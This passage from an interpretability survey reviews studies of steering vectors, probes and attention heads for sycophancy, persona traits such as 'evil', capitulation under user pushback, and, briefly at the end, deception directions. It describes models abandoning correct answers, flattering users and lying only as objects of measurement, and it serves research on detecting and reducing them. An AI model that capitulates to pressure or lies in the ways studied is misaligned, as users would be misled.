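Braun tested this in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. One set tests whether the model prefers small immediate rewards, with choices such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which differ in whether they already contain the answer, whether they include an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether they include five worked examples. An eighth type, with none of these, was left out because its positive and negative prompts would be identical. Each vector is the difference between the mean layer 13 activations for the positive and negative prompts, over 250 pairs.

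Vectors for the same behaviour had similar average effects, although the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun measured how far each vector moved the model towards the answer that matches the behaviour. The measure was the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. On average, every prompt type shifted the model towards the matching answer, and none was consistently the best. The vectors also succeeded and failed on the same question sets, and for many pairs of prompt types the effects correlated at more than 0.8 across the 36 sets. On the six sets easiest to steer, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23. On the six hardest, some prompt types shifted the model away from the matching answer on average.

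Despite these averages, the effect went in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of individual test questions, depending on the prompt type, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. The effects of different vectors also correlated much less across single questions than across sets. The vector from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to do better on the questions where they did worse.

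Could the low cosines just be noise? Braun checked how many pairs a stable vector needs by comparing vectors from small subsets with a reference vector from 500 pairs. With prefilled answers, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150 for most question sets. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which flatters the agreement. If $k$ is the noise variance of a single pair divided by the squared length of the true direction, the expected cosine between $n$ pairs and the 500 that contain them is

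$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + k/500}{1 + k/n}}$$

A value of 0.95 at $n$ = 150 gives $k \approx 24$. Two independent samples of 250 pairs would then give a cosine of $1/(1 + k/250) \approx 0.91$. So noise might reduce a true cosine of 1 to 0.91, but not to 0.07 or 0.44.

The vectors from instructions without a prefilled answer were even more stable. For most question sets, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95. These vectors did not steer better, however, and their stability doesn't mean that they capture the behaviour better. The instructions to show and to avoid a behaviour differ in much the same wording in every pair, which alone could explain the stability.

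The correlation across question sets is also weaker evidence of a shared basis than it looks, because some sets may be easy to steer with any reasonable vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* supports this. It measured whether steering made models mention a misleading hint in their reasoning. When a vector from one setting steered another, its effect correlated with how steerable the test setting was (0.87 across types of hint and 0.97 across question sets) much more than with how steerable the source setting was (0.11 and 0.22). Shared noise inflates the high figures. They fell to 0.41 and 0.75 when the two measurements used separate halves of the test questions, though halving the sample also lowers a correlation. In the largest model, vectors built in four different ways had nearly the same effect, raising the rate of mention by 24 to 28 percentage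 points on one question set. On another set, the vectors from two of these methods had a cosine of 0.80 with each other and about zero with the vectors found by optimisation.

Braun's tests are also limited because they used the same standard format for all seven vectors. This format matches the plain prefilled prompts, so it may favour the vector built from them. The results don't show how the vectors perform in other formats.

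### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested persona vectors, which are behaviour directions for character traits, across formats. They worked mainly with base models, which have had no chat training and only continue a text, so they elicited the trait through the kind of text they gave the model to continue. They chose "evil", meaning malicious intent to harm or manipulate people, because it was the easiest of their four traits to steer. They did not repeat this comparison for sycophancy.

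In the description format, a paragraph describes a character called Alex as malicious or kind, and the model continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". In the dialogue format, example conversations establish the character and the model writes Alex's next line. In the narration format, example stories establish the character and the model writes the next story. A second model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence. The researchers kept the continuations that passed on both scores, averaged the activations over the generated tokens, and took the difference in means.

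The cosine similarities between the three vectors were below 0.5 in both OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B. The table gives the mean steering effect in points, with the standard deviation across answers. The last row is for a vector made from all the retained continuations together.

| Vector from | OLMo: descriptions | OLMo: dialogues | OLMo: narration | Apertus: descriptions | Apertus: dialogues | Apertus: narration |
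|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 ± 26.5 | 21.5 ± 31.2 | 6.7 ± 22.7 | 25.9 ± 32.0 | 14.5 ± 25.3 | 14.8 ± 28.0 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 ± 26.1 | 18.8 ± 29.3 | 3.7 ± 18.2 | 12.7 ± 25.4 | 18.6 ± 26.4 | 5.3 ± 17.0 |
| Narration | 7.7 ± 21.8 | 25.5 ± 35.2 | 5.8 ± 19.9 | 23.0 ± 29.9 | 11.1 ± 22.1 | 21.3 ± 28.7 |
| All three | 9.0 ± 24.9 | 20.1 ± 28.7 | 8.3 ± 25.7 | 21.2 ± 31.6 | 15.6 ± 25.4 | 16.5 ± 28.5 |

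The standard deviations are mostly larger than the means, but they measure how much individual answers vary, not how uncertain the mean is. A mean of 8.8 with a standard deviation of 26.1 is roughly what you would get if one answer in ten rose by 90 points and the rest did not change. Two vectors with the same mean effect could therefore be changing different answers.

The uncertainty of the average depends on the number of independent answers. The evaluation used 20 prompts with ten continuations each. If all 200 answers were independent, the standard error of the 11.2 in the first cell would be 26.5/√200 = 1.9. If the ten continuations of a prompt always scored the same, it would be 26.5/√20 = 5.9. The actual standard error is between these two values. Vectors usually do work across formats. In the researchers' tests on OLMo, the effect was significant in eight of the nine combinations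 of single-format vector and test format, all except the dialogue vector on narration (p = 0.064).

Ranking the vectors is harder. On OLMo's dialogue prompts, the narration vector scored 6.7 points higher than the dialogue vector, but the standard error of that difference is between 3 and 10 if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different scoring model, the dialogue vector scored higher, at 47.8 against 33.9.

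The loss on Apertus is more convincing. On narration prompts, the narration vector raised the score by 21.3 points and the dialogue vector by 5.3, a gap of at least two standard errors even on the cautious count. The single-format vectors had an average effect on Apertus of 21.9 points when the formats matched and 13.6 when they did not. On OLMo, the averages were 11.9 and 12.3. Only Apertus therefore showed a clear loss, although cosines were below 0.5 in both models.

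An arbitrary vector of the same length probably would not have worked. In separate tests on OLMo, random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect, while the real ones had three to ten times as much. The real vectors did differ in their side effects, though. Steering with the description vector left OLMo's text with an average coherence of 56, compared with about 71 for the other two.

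Noise is harder to rule out here than in Braun's study. Only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for narration and 72% for descriptions. Vectors from the same format had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.99 when a different model did the filtering, while vectors from different formats had similarities of 0.43 to 0.48. But two filters may keep many of the same continuations, so the higher figures are not true split-half reliabilities. Still, noise alone could explain a cosine of 0.48 only if the reliabilities averaged about 0.48, which seems low for descriptions and narration.

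The behaviour itself may also have changed with the prompt format. The researchers sorted the steered answers by motive. In OLMo, harm as a means to an end was the most common motive whichever vector they used, but the description vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride and the dialogue vector more harm in the name of a principle. Sadism was very rare with OLMo's dialogue vector, but the dialogue vector in Apertus made it more pronounced, so format alone does not determine the mix of motives.

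### Function vectors

Comparing directions does not reveal which parts of the model produce them. Function vectors offer a way to find out, at least for simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They rely on attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention step, each of which adds its own output to the residual stream. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe the procedure, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024:

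1. Give the model prompts with worked examples of the task, keep those it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the 20 heads with the largest average effect.
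5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the task's function vector.

The quantity in step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{lj}) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_{lj} := \bar{a}_{lj}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $a_{lj}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, $\bar{a}_{lj}$ its average, $\tilde{p}$ the shuffled prompt and $y$ the correct answer. Adding the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model tends to make the model perform the task even when the prompt does not specify it. Unlike a difference in means, a function vector is computed without subtracting a negative set, so anything constant about the prompt's format stays in it.

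Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with text that does not convey the task: random tokens, encyclopedia passages, or instructions for other tasks. Across about 50 tasks, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

The top-ranked attention heads for instructions and for demonstrations were mostly different. Of the top 20 for each, 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Both overlaps are well above chance, since the models have 672 and 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs under instructions and demonstrations were also more alike.

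Counting only the top 20 heads probably makes the two sets look more separate than they are. Instructions act through many heads with small scores, so which of them reach the top 20 is partly arbitrary. Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads from one method with the activations from the other. Accuracy always fell, but it usually fell less with instruction heads and demonstration activations than the other way round. The heads that matter for instructions evidently carry some of the information that demonstrations convey.

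Adding both function vectors together generally worked better than adding either alone, which suggests they have complementary effects. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models and tests, so some of the gain comes just from the stronger intervention.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In four Llama and Qwen models, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had found that the vectors from multiple-choice prompts cluster together regardless of the relation.

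Steering with these vectors shows what they contain. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The antonym vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised that of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

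When the researchers inserted head outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, they identified the same causally important heads as before. The same heads produce different vectors when the answer format changes, whereas switching from demonstrations to instructions involves mostly different heads.

### Format, curvature or mechanism

Token position accounts for some of the low cosines. Braun read the activation at the answer when it was prefilled, where the model is about to produce the text that follows, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The lowest cosine between these two groups was 0.07, compared with 0.25 within the prefilled group and 0.32 within the other. But position doesn't explain all of the low cosines, because the three vectors without a prefilled answer all came from the last prompt token and their cosines with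 each other were still only 0.32 to 0.44. It also cannot explain the persona vectors, which average over all the generated tokens.

Format in a broader sense explains more. The bracket and the French words are direct evidence that a vector can encode the form of the answer along with the task, or even instead of it. This evidence applies less to Braun's vectors, because the positive and negative prompts of each type share a format. Most of the format should therefore cancel, although the wording of the instructions and examples does not.

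Braun prefers another explanation, in which each prompt type gives a different linear approximation of one nonlinear representation. Suppose a behaviour grows stronger along a curve that starts flat and becomes steep. A prompt type that moves activations along the early part might give the direction (5, 1), while one that moves them along the later part might give (1, 5). The cosine between these directions is 10/26 = 0.38, although both follow the same curve. This would explain low cosines with similar average effects, and behaviours that resist steering whatever the prompt. But separate mechanisms would produce the same results if some question sets were easier to steer than others, as the faithfulness results suggest they are. Testing for a curve would require activations at several strengths of the behaviour in each format, and Braun compared only two.

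The best evidence for different mechanisms is the small overlap between instruction heads and demonstration heads. Low cosine similarity between vectors adds little to this evidence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared methods that steer Llama 3.2 3B towards sycophancy by adding a vector at every layer. The methods' vectors had low similarity to one another even in layers where the steered activations closely matched those that a prompt produces. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out that their method missed a common task representation.

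Opiełka and colleagues did find one, by selecting heads differently. They checked whether each head's outputs were more alike for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format. The sum of the best heads' outputs, which they call a concept vector, raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when taken from English, French and multiple-choice prompts respectively. But few of these heads were also among the most causally important, and the two top-20 lists shared only zero to four heads, depending on the model. Concept vectors also had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained the relation. Probes that transfer across formats may rely on heads like the ones that make up concept vectors.

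## Sycophancy under personas, pressure and pushback

Two sycophancy directions can differ because researchers elicited the behaviour in different ways, counted different behaviours as sycophancy, or used different models. Only the first difference bears directly on whether sycophancy has the same internal basis however it is elicited. For example, even if flattery and agreement with a false claim have different directions, a role prompt and an insistent user might still produce the false agreement in the same way. Few studies vary the elicitation method while keeping the behaviour and the model fixed.

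### Personas compared with social pressure

Jain and colleagues come closest to testing whether sycophancy has the same internal basis however it is elicited. They elicited three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B with personas in the system prompt: a warm persona who wants harmony, an ingratiating one who seeks approval, and an anxious one who avoids conflict. They then wrote 80 scenarios with no persona, 20 for each kind of sycophancy and 20 neutral ones. The other person was vulnerable and wanted reassurance in the warm scenarios, could offer promotion or status in the ingratiating ones, and was hostile and might retaliate in the anxious ones.

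The researchers trained a probe to tell the three personas apart and applied it to the 60 pressure scenarios, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The probe was right 35% of the time at layer 18 and 45% at layer 22. When they standardised the two sets of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58.3% and 81.7%.

Standardising helps because the persona prompts, which all include the same instruction to play a role, shift every activation by roughly the same vector. Suppose that along some axis the warm persona gives 6 and the anxious one 4, so the probe draws its boundary at 5. Without a persona, the matching scenarios give 1 and −1. Both fall below 5, and the probe labels both anxious. If each set has its own mean subtracted, 5 for the personas and 0 for the scenarios, the values become 1 and −1 in both. Jain and colleagues also divided by each set's own standard deviation:

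$$z^P = \frac{x^P - \mu^P}{\sigma^P}, \qquad z^F = \frac{x^F - \mu^F}{\sigma^F}$$

where $P$ marks the persona prompts and $F$ the persona-free scenarios.

Subtracting the mean limits what the 81.7% can show, because it removes anything that all three kinds of sycophancy share, as well as the effect of the role instruction. The probe therefore tests whether the *differences between* kinds carry over from personas to pressure, not whether sycophancy itself does. A four-way version of the test added honest behaviour, using a neutral persona and the neutral scenarios. Its accuracy peaked at 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

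The three-way figure is also uncertain, as it amounts to 49 of 60 scenarios at the best of six layers, with a standard error of about 5 points. The researchers read the activations before the model replied, so the labels show only the pressure each scenario was written to apply. A probe that detects talk of conflict would find it in both the description of the anxious persona and a scenario about a hostile colleague, whether or not the model went on to agree.

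The directions aligned only weakly across the two methods, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.12, five to seven times the random baseline for 3,584 dimensions. Noise probably lowers these cosines because there were only 20 scenarios of each kind, but Jain and colleagues did not report split-half reliabilities that would show by how much.

### What the three personas have in common

Under the persona prompts, the three kinds of sycophancy look much more alike. Jain and colleagues subtracted the neutral persona's activations and averaged the differences for each kind. At layer 18, the cosine similarities between these averages were 0.63 to 0.87, and about 40% of their variance lay along dimensions that all three shared. The researchers interpret this common direction as a general shift into sycophancy and suggest that ordinary sycophancy vectors capture it.

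Some of that similarity comes from the design. All three differences subtract the same neutral persona, which would produce cosines of about 0.5 even if the three personas were unrelated. The sycophantic personas also have descriptions roughly three times as long as the neutral one. One attention head in layer 22 attended more to the persona description under all three, by nearly the same amount, which suggests that the common direction partly reflects reading a long description. An equally detailed persona in the study that insists on accuracy would have been a better control, but the researchers collected only its answers, not its activations.

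They next tested whether the directions cause the behaviour. For each persona they took the eight main directions of its differences from the neutral persona and added the average difference along those directions to runs with the neutral prompt. This recovered 0.98 of the ingratiating persona's full effect, 0.86 of the warm persona's and 0.40 of the anxious persona's. Only the figure for the ingratiating persona is reliable. Its standard deviation across situations was 0.34, compared with 2.3 for the others, and the anxious persona's figure ranged from 0.12 to 1.53 depending on how many directions they used.

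Removing the directions from runs with a sycophantic persona had little effect. The researchers scored removal as

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{ablate}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much an intervention changes the model's next-token predictions. The three terms are the divergences from removing the persona's directions, removing random directions, and setting the whole layer's output to zero. No score exceeded 0.07, even with 32 directions removed.

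Jain and colleagues plausibly conclude that the model stores the information redundantly. Their intervention also made it easy for the model to recover, because they removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token. The persona description stayed in the context, where attention heads in later layers could read it again. When Irpan and colleagues overwrote activations to remove a user's suggestion, overwriting a single layer likewise had much less effect than overwriting all layers and positions together. The scale also makes the effect look small, because zeroing a whole layer can wreck the model's predictions. An ablation could therefore stop the model from agreeing and still get a low score.

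### Facts, opinions and double dissociation

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) holds the elicitation method fixed and varies the subtype of sycophancy and the model. In every conversation, the user makes a claim, the model declines to endorse it, and the user pushes back with one of ten stock phrases. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim, then accepts it after the pushback. In opinion sycophancy, the model first stays neutral on a matter of opinion, then adopts the user's view.

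The researchers borrow the concept of double dissociation from cognitive science. If a brain injury impairs reading but not arithmetic, both may still depend on one process that reading relies on more heavily. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules that explanation out. In a language model, a double dissociation would require one intervention that changes factual sycophancy but not opinion sycophancy, and another that does the opposite.

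They trained a probe on each subtype and tested it on both. The table gives AUROCs.

| Probe trained on | Gemma 3 12B: factual | Gemma 3 12B: opinion | Llama 3.1 8B: factual | Llama 3.1 8B: opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion sycophancy | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on one kind of sycophancy, factual or opinion, worked nearly as well on the other kind in Gemma but much worse in Llama. The steering vectors differed between the models in the same way. In Gemma, the factual and opinion vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each changed either kind of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points over the range of strengths tested. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, while the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy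 by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11.

Llama therefore shows at most a partial double dissociation. On the other subtype, each vector still had a third to a half of the effect of that subtype's own vector, which is more than a cosine of −0.11 would suggest. The probe trained on both subtypes also did as well on each as the specialised probes. This could mean that Llama has a shared direction that neither specialised probe found, or that the combined probe adds two separate directions.

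Baez and colleagues also steered Llama with a separate strength for each of the two vectors. This lowered factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined vector. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths offer more settings to choose from than one.

The more important finding is that the two subtypes looked nearly unified in one model and mostly separate in the other, even though the elicitation method and procedure were the same. So if a role-prompt vector built in Gemma generalised better or worse than a pushback vector built in Llama, a researcher could not attribute the difference to the elicitation method.

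### Agreement with true and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish three behaviours that people often lump together. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement means repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise means flattering the user. In the main experiments they used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. For each behaviour, they computed the difference in means between examples of that behaviour and all other examples.

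In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. This fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that early layers represent agreement in general and later layers separate sycophantic from genuine agreement.

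A simpler account fits these cosines too. Suppose later layers represent agreement along one axis, $A$, and the truth of the user's claim along a perpendicular axis, $T$. Relative to their common centre, the four possible cases are then

- agreeing with a false claim: $A - T$
- agreeing with a true claim: $A + T$
- rejecting a false claim: $-A - T$
- rejecting a true claim: $-A + T$

If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(A - T)$ for sycophantic agreement and $\tfrac{4}{3}(A + T)$ for genuine agreement. The cosine between them is

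$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert^2 - \lVert T \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2 + \lVert T \rVert^2}$$

This is 0.99 when $T$ is 7% of the length of $A$, and 0.07 when it is 93%. The directions can become almost perpendicular without a separate mechanism for sycophancy, as long as the model represents more and more strongly that the user is wrong. Sycophancy would then overlap with representations of truth and lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports such an overlap in the attention heads of twelve open-weight models. However, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) argues that heads found by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness.

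Steering tests whether the behaviours change independently. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.63 / 1.02 | 8.67 / 0.40 | 9.34 / 0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.40 / 1.51 | 4.13 / 0.24 | 3.86 / 0.00 |
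| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.09 / 0.55 | 7.55 / 2.20 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

The starting points partly explain why these effects look so selective. Without steering, the model accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. A vector that pushed towards agreement in general would therefore raise sycophantic agreement but could not raise genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. A vector that pushed towards disagreement would lower genuine agreement but could hardly lower sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero.

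A harder test, using questions that invite common misconceptions, avoids much of this problem. Qwen3 30B initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%, so both rates had room to rise under a general push towards agreement. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour, and the ratio for the genuine-agreement vector was 2.9.

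Vennemeyer and colleagues also used SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which the user keeps up pressure over several turns without stating the claim outright. They built new vectors from labelled responses to the benchmark. The sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, raising it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither vector affected praise. The experiment shows that the subtypes can be separated under both kinds of pressure, but it does not show that the same vector works under both, because the researchers did not apply the vectors from single-turn questions to these conversations.

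### A sycophancy vector that reduces all agreement

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama 3 8B both sides of each of 25 topics. For example, the user says that cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in another. A model that agrees both times is deferring to the user. For well-established facts, one side is true, so agreeing with that side is correct, and a good sycophancy vector should not affect that agreement.

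Buchan made a vector by subtracting the model's average activation before agreement from its average before disagreement, then added it while the model ran. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on true factual statements with a similar starting level of agreement. The vector therefore reduced agreement in general, but reduced sycophantic agreement far more. In a smaller check with a random vector, the gap between the two reductions was 7 points instead of 75.

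This seems to contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, but the two studies built their vectors differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement among the negative examples for sycophantic agreement. Buchan put both kinds of agreement on the same side of the subtraction, so that method could not distinguish them. If a study never tests agreement with true claims, its sycophancy vector may well be an agreement vector.

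Activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces in Buchan's study. The subspaces' similarity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces, so its alignment with them does not explain why sycophantic agreement fell more. The different subspaces may partly reflect different subjects, since most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, while the topics for the other kind of agreement were facts.

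Buchan's comparison of prompts bears more directly on elicitation. In the main experiment, the prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation and asked for a genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. The model agreed with users on the sycophantic topics 93% of the time. With no role, it agreed 5% of the time, and as an expert giving an honest assessment, 2%. Buchan had chosen these topics because the model agreed with both sides under the casual prompt, which inflates the 93% somewhat but cannot explain so large a drop. The user's opinion was the same in all three cases, but it elicited almost no agreement without a role that encouraged agreement.

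The vector's effect also depended on the role in the prompt. At the same strength, the vector built under the casual framing reduced agreement with true statements by 3 points under that framing, but by 30 points (from 100% to 70%) when the prompt gave no role. A cross-steering test between a role prompt and plain user pressure could therefore show different effects even if the vector acts on the same component in both, because the prompt also affects how easily the model's other answers change.

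### Directions that predict capitulation

Most of the vectors above come from activations recorded during or after the model's reply, so they may partly represent what the model has just written rather than what led it to agree. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) instead uses activations from the last token before the reply. The models answered trivia questions and then received one of four objections: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or an appeal to what other people think. The researchers looked for a direction that separated conversations in which the model dropped a correct answer from those in which it kept the answer.

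The researchers found little evidence of a direction that worked across questions. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the difference in means had an AUROC of 0.81, but this was measured on the same conversations used to compute it. With about 30 activation dimensions for every conversation, a difference in means can separate almost any labelling of those conversations. When the researchers scored each question with a direction built from the other questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With several hundred conversations, it was 0.58 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.55 in Llama 3.2 1B. The same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had objected, so it could find a direction when there was one.

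Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested eight models in a follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*. They found directions that passed their threshold of 0.70 only in the three models with at least 7 billion parameters. They then projected the direction out at every layer in three models, including one that had failed the threshold. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

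| Model | AUROC | Rate before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Llama is the clearest case of a direction that predicts the behaviour without driving it. The direction passed the threshold, but the interval rules out ablation reducing capitulation as much as it did in Qwen 7B. Llama's text became repetitive in 13% of conversations both with and without the ablation. In Qwen 7B the direction contributes, but about three quarters of the capitulation remained after ablation.

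The researchers propose that the further a direction clears the threshold, the more likely it is to have a causal effect. Three models are too few to establish this. Qwen 1.5B's interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, and the difference between the two Qwen models is only about one standard error.

When the probe is applied seems to matter a great deal. For factual sycophancy under pushback in Llama 3.1 8B, Baez and colleagues' probe reached 0.91 at the end of the reply, compared with 0.71 before it. The data and estimators also differ, but a probe with access to the finished reply has an obvious advantage. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes on examples that included the model's second answer, and reached 99.6% accuracy from the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B. Steering with residual-stream probes raised the model's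 accuracy after an objection from 42.6% to only 46.9%, compared with 48.1% for an instruction to stay truthful and 53.6% for steering a small set of attention heads.

Strong steering with a vector does not show that sycophancy has the same internal basis however it is elicited. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that a vector averaged over sycophantic responses controls the behaviour well but captures only part of the internal state behind sycophancy that arises from ordinary prompts. If so, two prompts that elicit sycophancy could share the part that the vector misses.

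### Four kinds of pushback

The capitulation experiments also let us compare forms of pressure on the same task and model. Aamir and Bin Adil built a separate direction for each kind of objection. Across the eight models, all 46 cosines between these directions were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 in Llama 8B, from 0.44 to 0.74 in Qwen 14B and from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen 7B.

That suggests a shared component, but one bias may raise the cosines and another lowers them. The models faced the same questions under all four objections, so if they tend to give way on questions they are unsure about, every direction will contain that uncertainty, which would raise the cosines even without a common response to pressure. Sampling noise lowers the cosines. The sample for Qwen 7B's emotional-appeal direction included only 11 conversations in which the model gave way, and the model's two lowest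 cosines both involve that direction.

The researchers avoid the first bias in their main directions by comparing conversations about the same question. But they used each kind of objection only once per question, so any two conversations with different outcomes also had different objections, and the direction can partly reflect the objection's wording. Removing both problems would require several paraphrases of the same kind of objection for every question.

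The effect of each objection also depends on the model. In Qwen 7B, plain doubt alone overturned the answer to 49 questions and an emotional appeal alone overturned 15. In Llama 8B, the counts were 19 and 45. The researchers varied the wording of each objection in this study. In their earlier study, they used a single sentence for each kind, and emotional appeals seemed much more effective than plain doubt in Llama 1B. That difference disappeared with the new wordings.

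One reason to expect some common basis is that pressure from a user may be a special case of a broader influence from information in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models also revise their answers towards positions attributed to other sources. It also finds that this tendency rises and falls with deference to users and relies on overlapping weights. An expert's claim and a friend's opinion could then change a model's answer through the same process. This account fits less easily when a user only expresses doubt, because the user has not offered an alternative answer.

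### Persona vectors that point elsewhere

A vector can also reduce sycophancy without resembling a sycophancy vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used vectors that other researchers had extracted for general roles in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, including the critical roles Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. The three critical-role vectors achieved much of the effect of a vector built specifically for sycophancy. However, no role vector had a cosine above 0.17 in magnitude with that vector, so less than 3% of any role vector's squared length lay along its direction.

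The small overlap between the critical-role vectors and the purpose-built vector cannot explain why the critical-role vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma. The purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy, so the researchers subtract it to make the model less sycophantic. The critical-role vectors reduced sycophancy when added, but their cosines with the purpose-built vector were zero or above, so any overlap would, if anything, have increased sycophancy.

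The low cosines are still weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The purpose-built vector comes from the last token of multiple-choice prompts, while the role vectors come from free responses. This difference in position and format lowers cosines by itself. The vectors could also act through the same later components.

In Qwen, some of the reduction in sycophancy may occur whichever vector is added. The sycophancy score is the log-odds of the answer that matches the user's opinion. Random vectors of the same strength lowered it by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the critical roles and 1.97 for the purpose-built vector. The effects of random vectors varied so much that those of the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

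The effect of a role vector could also differ between models. Adding the vectors for two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while subtracting them reduced it in Qwen. A prompt that tells the model to be a contrarian might reduce sycophancy in both, but the study did not test the corresponding prompts.

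## Deception that is instructed and deception that is not

Most published deception directions come from prompts that tell the model to lie. These prompts produce lies on demand, and researchers can label each reply by the instruction it followed. Without an instruction, lies are scarce. When Ying and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B science questions along with a supposed expert's preferred answer, its sycophancy rate was only 8.5%. Researchers also have to check that each uninstructed false statement is a lie and not a mistake.

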